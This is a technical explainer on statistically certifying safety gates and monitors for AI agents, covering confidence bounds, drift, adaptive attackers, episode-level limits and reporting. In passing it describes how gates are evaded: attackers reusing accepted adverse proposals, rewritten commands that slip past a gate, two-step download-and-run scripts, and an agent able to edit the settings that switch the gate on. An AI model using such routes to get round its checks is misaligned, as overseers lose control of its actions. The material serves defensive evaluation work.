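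Declaring too little drift can lead the method to authorize actions that exceed the limit. If the tester in our example allows 0.1 points a month and the true drift is 0.2, then after four months the method guarantees only that the rate is at most 1.4%. Deng also simulated actions whose current risk was 5% above the limit, which the method should refuse. With the correct allowance, it wrongly authorized them at most 4% of the time. With half that allowance, it did so up to 61% of the time, and with no allowance, almost 100% of the time.

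Declaring too large an allowance is safe but can make the method useless. An allowance 1.5 times the correct one cut the average chance of authorizing a safe action from 29.5% to 1.2%. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from historical data, but the audits were too sparse to rule out changes of about 8 to 16 times the limit. The allowance is therefore a judgement the organization has to defend, and frequent fresh sampling is the best way to keep it small. Deng simulated the audits from public datasets, so the study doesn't show how well a real bank would choose its allowance.

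### People who respond to the gate

An attacker who learns which adverse actions the gate authorizes will concentrate on proposing those. This can change the population of proposed actions much faster than ordinary drift does, and in the worst direction. The test measures how the gate handles the proposals that existed when the tester drew the sample. Once the proposals depend on the gate's mistakes, the test's bound no longer applies to their adverse-action rate.

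The example gate's false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 1.98%. An attacker who finds one adverse proposal that the gate accepts can submit it again, and the gate will probably accept it again. If the gate normally authorizes 90 harmless actions a day and the attacker adds ten adverse ones, the adverse-action rate is 10%. Testing on 15,000 adverse proposals instead of 150 could show that such proposals are rarer, but the rate would still be 10% if the attacker found one and reused it ten times a day.

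*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) expresses this as an extra term. Let β be the chance that a gate misses an ordinary violation at its chosen threshold. An adversary who acts only after calibration adds up to η, which depends on how much the adversary is able to change. In a case where each of H steps is a violation and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − min(1, β + η))^H

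With β = 2%, 20 such steps give a 33% chance of at least one miss. If the adversary adds three percentage points to the miss rate (η = 3%), the chance rises to 64%. Calibration on ordinary violations estimates β but gives no information about η. Like Deng's drift allowance, η has to come from an argument about what the adversary can do. Without one, there is no useful bound.

Some of the studies above explicitly exclude this case. Khazem's guarantee covers unrelated identities that happen to look alike, but not deliberate look-alikes. Gao states that the monitor's certificates are not adversarial.

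Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a certificate covers the period of assessment, not what happens after an adversary responds to it. A stricter test doesn't remove this limit, but continued monitoring helps if approval can be withdrawn. In one of Singh's simulations, an agent under attack committed an average of 12.0 violations over 24 tasks without monitoring and 3.8 with a monitor that could stop it permanently. Much of the improvement came from stopping early, since the monitored agent carried out only about 12 tasks. It still committed about one violation for every three tasks, so the monitor limited the total harm but didn't make the actions it allowed safe. Such monitoring also needs reliable labels soon after each action, and it comes too late for irreversible harm.

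A tester could respond to all these difficulties by refusing to certify anything. Singh notes that such a tester would have no harmful events after certification. Comparing testers on that count is therefore meaningful only if each must also certify unattacked systems with some minimum probability. A similar zero arose unintentionally in one of Gao's tests. The calibration data contained only 23 independent safe cases, and Gao's method needs at least 29 to set a threshold for a 10% budget. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao calls the resulting false-alarm rate of zero "mechanical" and prints dashes in the results table instead.

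## Deciding on the bound and reporting it

The user certifies the gate only if the upper bound U is at most the tolerance α. The example gate has a U of 0.50%, so it passes at a tolerance of 1%. At a tolerance of 0.1% it fails, even though it authorized no adverse action in the test. No gate can get a bound below 0.50% from a test with 600 authorized actions, so this failure doesn't show that the gate is unsafe.

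### Certified, over the limit or undecided

To show that a gate exceeds the tolerance, the tester needs a lower confidence bound L, a number that is above the true rate in at most a fraction δ of repeated tests. The exact formula is

L = Beta⁻¹(δ; k, n − k + 1)

and L is 0 when k is 0. If U is at most α, the gate passes. If L is above α, the test has shown that the gate exceeds the tolerance. Otherwise the question stays open. For 600 authorized actions, a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the outcomes are:

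| Adverse actions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Certified |
| 2 to 10 | Undecided |
| 11 or more | Shown to exceed 1% |

The tester doesn't have to divide the error level between the two claims. If the true rate is within the tolerance, only the claim that the gate exceeds it can be false, and if the true rate is above the tolerance, only the certificate can be. Either way, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%.

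The undecided range is wide. A gate with a true rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, is not certified in 80% of such tests. A gate with a true rate of 2% ends up undecided about a third of the time. The plan should therefore specify what happens to an undecided gate. For example, its actions could continue to require human approval until it passes a larger test on new data.

All three outcomes occur in a surgical study by Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*. Before a surgeon removing a gall bladder places the first clip, the anatomy should be clearly visible. Software watches the video and either confirms that it is or asks the surgeon to keep checking. A false confirmation occurs when the software confirms a video that a panel of three experts judged insufficient. In "disputed" videos, one of the three experts disagreed with that verdict. The tolerance was 10%, and the study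 compared a standard threshold with a stricter one designed to protect disputed videos too. These are the exact one-sided 95% bounds:

| Threshold and videos | False confirmations | L | U | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, disputed | 8 of 39 | 10.6% | 34% | Exceeds 10% |
| Stricter, all insufficient | 7 of 238 | 1.4% | 5.5% | Within 10% |
| Stricter, disputed | 2 of 39 | 0.9% | 15.3% | Undecided |

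Xiang and colleagues rightly claim only that they found no violation in the last row. With 39 videos, only a result of zero could have shown compliance. They also calculate that if the true rate had been 20%, their test would have had just a 38% chance of detecting a violation. The bounds assume the videos are independent, which is doubtful for videos from the same hospital.

The rate in this study is a false-acceptance rate, so the second row doesn't mean that a confirmation is trustworthy. The stricter threshold confirmed 15 videos, and 7 of them were insufficient, so the equivalent of the adverse-action rate is 47%, with an upper bound of 70%. On the development data, no threshold could be certified to keep that rate at or below 30%.

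### What to say about a policy that fails

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* presents a method that chooses an action for each patient from a medical image and bounds the share of severe cases that get a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. The method certifies a policy only if exact bounds support both the limit on this share and a separate requirement on how often the system's list of possible diagnoses includes the right one. Undecided policies get a separate label.

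If no policy passes, the method still recommends one but marks the evidence as descriptive. The label is "expected-risk" if the rates meet their limits after adding one to both counts, as in conformal risk control, and "empirical" if only the raw rates do. The method withholds any subgroup claim that fails.

For chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the method chose the same policy at limits of 5% and 1%. The upper bound on its error rate, calculated from 366 severe cases, was 4.69%, so the policy received a certificate at 5% and a descriptive label at 1%. Its error rate on separate test images was 0.50%, so it may well meet the 1% limit. But after the study's correction for testing many policies, a certificate at 1% would have required at least 1,233 severe cases, even with no errors, so 366 cases were too few whatever the results.

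The subgroup labels matter when harm is concentrated in a rare condition. For skin images, the policy passed at 5% for severe cases overall. It also made no errors on the 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but the bound for that cancer was 21.6%, so the method did not certify the policy for it. Someone who saw only the overall certificate could easily assume that it covered this cancer.

### From one action to many

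A certificate for a rate per action says little about a month of use until the user multiplies the rate by the number of actions. The user may also want the chance of at least one failure, which for N independent actions at rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Actions | Rate 0.5% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

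Whether failures are independent affects the chance of at least one failure, but not the expected number. If failures come in clusters, most batches of 1,000 actions may contain none and a few may contain dozens.

For the next 1,000 authorized actions to have at most a 5% chance of including an adverse one, the adverse-action rate must be at most 0.0051%. Showing that with 95% confidence requires testing 58,404 authorized actions and finding none adverse, or about 58 tested actions for each future one.

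Starting from the number of adverse actions the user can accept is usually more practical. A company that can accept one per quarter, and expects its gate to authorize 10,000 actions in that time, needs a tolerance of 0.01%.

### Dividing an episode's limit among its steps

Suppose a user wants at most 1% of episodes to contain an adverse action, and each episode has at most H = 20 authorized actions. The share of episodes with an adverse action is at most 20 times the rate per action, so a limit of 1%/20 = 0.05% per action is enough. This argument, called a union bound, holds even if one error in an episode makes others more likely.

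Certifying the limit of 0.05% takes 5,990 clean actions, each of which should come from a different episode so that they are independent. If the tester counts whole episodes instead, 299 clean ones are enough. The labelling work is about the same, since 299 episodes contain up to 5,980 actions, but the tester runs only a twentieth as many episodes.

The per-action limit of 0.05% can also be much stricter than necessary. If errors always filled a whole episode, a per-action rate of 1% would keep the rate of bad episodes at 1%. If errors were independent, the per-action limit could rise only to 0.0502%.

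*What Can Be Enforced?* applies the same division to the false-acceptance rate, using conformal risk control to hold the chance of missing a violation at the episode limit divided by H. This keeps the average share of unsafe episodes within the limit. The paper also shows that calibrating on whole episodes avoids the factor of H.

Its experiments show that small limits require many examples. The researchers split 35 instructions from attackers roughly in half, with 18 for calibration and the rest for testing. At a limit of 5% for a single decision, all 23 language models used as judges got a threshold that blocked everything. Better judges could not have avoided this, because the lowest limit conformal risk control can certify from 18 examples is 5.3%. Dividing the 5% among 20 steps would give a limit of 0.25% per step and require at least 399 calibration examples.

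### Recomputing published bounds

A reader who knows k and n can check a published bound in a minute, and often finds a choice that the report didn't state. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether three language models respect a user's refusal. Each model was given 100 retail tasks in which the user rejected a proposed action, and no model carried out a rejected action. They report an upper bound of 3.7% for each model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a similar count from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to a harmful response.

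| Result | Published upper limit | Exact one-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean approvals, 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Rejected actions carried out, 0 of 100 | 3.7% | 2.95% |
| Claude 2 prompts, 4 of 328 | 3.09% | 2.8% |
| Disputed surgical videos, 2 of 39 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Severe eye disease, 0 of 65 | 13.2% | 4.5% |

The 3.7% is the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval, 1.96²/(100 + 1.96²). It is higher than the exact one-sided bound, so the choice of formula is conservative here. The unit of counting matters more, because the 100 tasks share 50 customers and 12 kinds of decision. If tasks for the same customer tend to have similar outcomes, the cautious count is 0 of 50, which gives an exact one-sided bound of 5.8%. Counting by kind of decision raises that bound to 22%.

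The Claude 2 figure has a similar problem. Kaur notes that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the model card counts harmful cases by prompt. Users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

The last row comes from *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, which tested a policy for diabetic eye disease. Its bound is nearly three times the plain bound because the study divided its error level among many candidate policies and checks. A reader who didn't know this would take one of the two numbers for a mistake.

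### Approvals under human review

The bound for ten clean approvals comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, by two authors at a company that makes such a gate. They propose that the required number depend on the kind of action. At 95% confidence, an agent would need 29 approvals in a row to edit documentation unattended (a 10% tolerance), 59 to run ordinary shell commands (5%) and 149 to change business logic (2%). For 13 of their 33 classes, including credential access and destructive commands, no number of approvals is enough. They acknowledge that their shipped software still defaults to ten for every class that can qualify.

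A rejection resets the count, so reaching 59 in a row can take far more than 59 approvals. The paper gives an average of 392 for an agent that fails 5% of the time. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time qualifies after about 5,000 approvals on average. The flaw in the rule is that any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually have 59 successes in a row. The 95% confidence therefore applies only to the first attempt. A betting test avoids this problem because it continues through failures without restarting.

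Each combination of resource and class also qualifies separately. If an operator has 100 combinations, all just over the tolerance, about five will wrongly qualify even on the first attempt.

An agent looks safer than it is when careful reviewers stop bad actions before they can count, and also when careless reviewers approve bad actions, which then count as clean. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 14% of the planted dangerous commands. If an agent's reviewers were equally inattentive, 598 clean approvals would bound its failure rate at about 3.7% instead of 0.5%.

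Stopping an action can also change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* compared runs of 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the stricter of two gates, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Similarly, an agent may respond to a reviewer's refusal by trying something it would not have tried without a reviewer.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by recording what the gate would decide while people still review every action. Each proposed action the gate would have authorized then counts as a trial, and experts label every trial, including those the reviewer stopped. The agent still receives corrections during this period, so the results may not hold once the reviewers leave.

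### Very small tolerances

A tolerance of α requires about 3/α clean actions, so one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 and one in a million requires about three million. A team that labels 1,000 authorized actions a day would need about eight years to label three million, and the gate would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Kaur measures how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or half that. A benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful answer is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one:

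(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, which is only slightly below 50%. Choosing a wider contrast doesn't help much, since the likelihood ratio would still be 0.59 even if the alternative were a model that never does harm.

The same clean result is strong evidence about common harms. If the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%, it lowers the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate:

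| Higher rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence. The calculation assumes independent prompts and a fixed scoring rule. If the judge also counts borderline answers, the measured rate rises, and 100,000 prompts may be enough to test the category.

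Researchers on self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a RAND Corporation study that started from the fatality rate of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no higher requires 275 million miles without a fatality.

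### Evidence that testing alone can't supply

Zhao and colleagues reply that engineers usually know something about the car before the road test. If they are 90% confident that it already meets a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs only 69 million fatality-free miles. If they are only 10% confident, it needs 476 million, which is more than the classical method requires.

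Their method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. When there are no failures, it puts probability θ on a rate exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. For small rates, 95% posterior confidence then takes about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

trials without a failure. Applied to a gate with a tolerance of 0.1% and a design goal of 0.01%, this gives 830 clean actions if θ is 90%, compared with 2,995 for the exact bound. If θ is 10%, it gives 5,710.

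The formula also shows how much of the conclusion comes from the prior. At θ = 95%, n is zero, so the gate passes without a test. The result is a different kind of confidence, the probability that this gate meets its limit, and it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those reasons could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

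With importance sampling, the tester tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for that. Suppose payments make up 1% of the actions a gate authorizes, and the rest are harmless file reads. If none of 600 tested payments is adverse, the bound is 0.50% for payments and 0.005% for all authorized actions. Getting the same overall bound from a random sample would take about 60,000 actions, none of them adverse. But the tester has to know the share of payments, since the overall bound doubles if that share is really 2%, and has to know that the other actions are harmless. If the other actions need testing too, and none of 600 is adverse, the overall bound rises to 0.61%.

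Skilled attackers can also make each trial more informative. In an example by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety. The tester therefore has to measure both success rates, starting with a model known to be unsafe.

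Structural safeguards can make some harms impossible instead of rare. One policy in *What Can Be Enforced?* caps the total an agent may transfer to any recipient in a day. A fixed rule with a reliable clock can enforce the cap exactly by adding up the amounts, so bounding the rate of transfers over the cap requires no sample. A fixed rule can't exactly enforce a ban on emailing personal data, because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal data.

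A fixed rule protects only against what it recognizes, and only if the agent can't get around it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* rewrote risky commands using eight techniques that left their effect unchanged, and its gate recognized an average of 52% of the commands per technique. The gate recognized none of the three that downloaded a script in one step and ran it in another. An agent with command-line access could also edit the settings that switch the gate on.

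### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier AI models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Kaur's proposed template has 22 fields. A shorter one is enough for a reader to recompute a bound on the adverse-action rate and judge where it applies. Here it is for the example gate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adverse actions (k) | 0 |
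| Trials (n) | 600 |
| Denominator | Authorized actions |
| Unit | One action, each from a different session and task |
| Error level (δ) | 0.05 |
| Sidedness | One-sided, upper |
| Formula | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
| Candidates and looks | One frozen gate, one look at the results |
| Authorization rate | 600 of 1,000 proposals (60%) |
| Population and date | Customers' coding sessions, September 2026 |
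| Upper bound and tolerance | 0.50%, against 1% fixed before the test |
| Outcome | Certified |

Every entry can change the outcome. For example, if the developer had picked this gate from 100 candidates using the same test split, the same counts would give a bound of 1.26%, and the gate would be undecided at its 1% tolerance.
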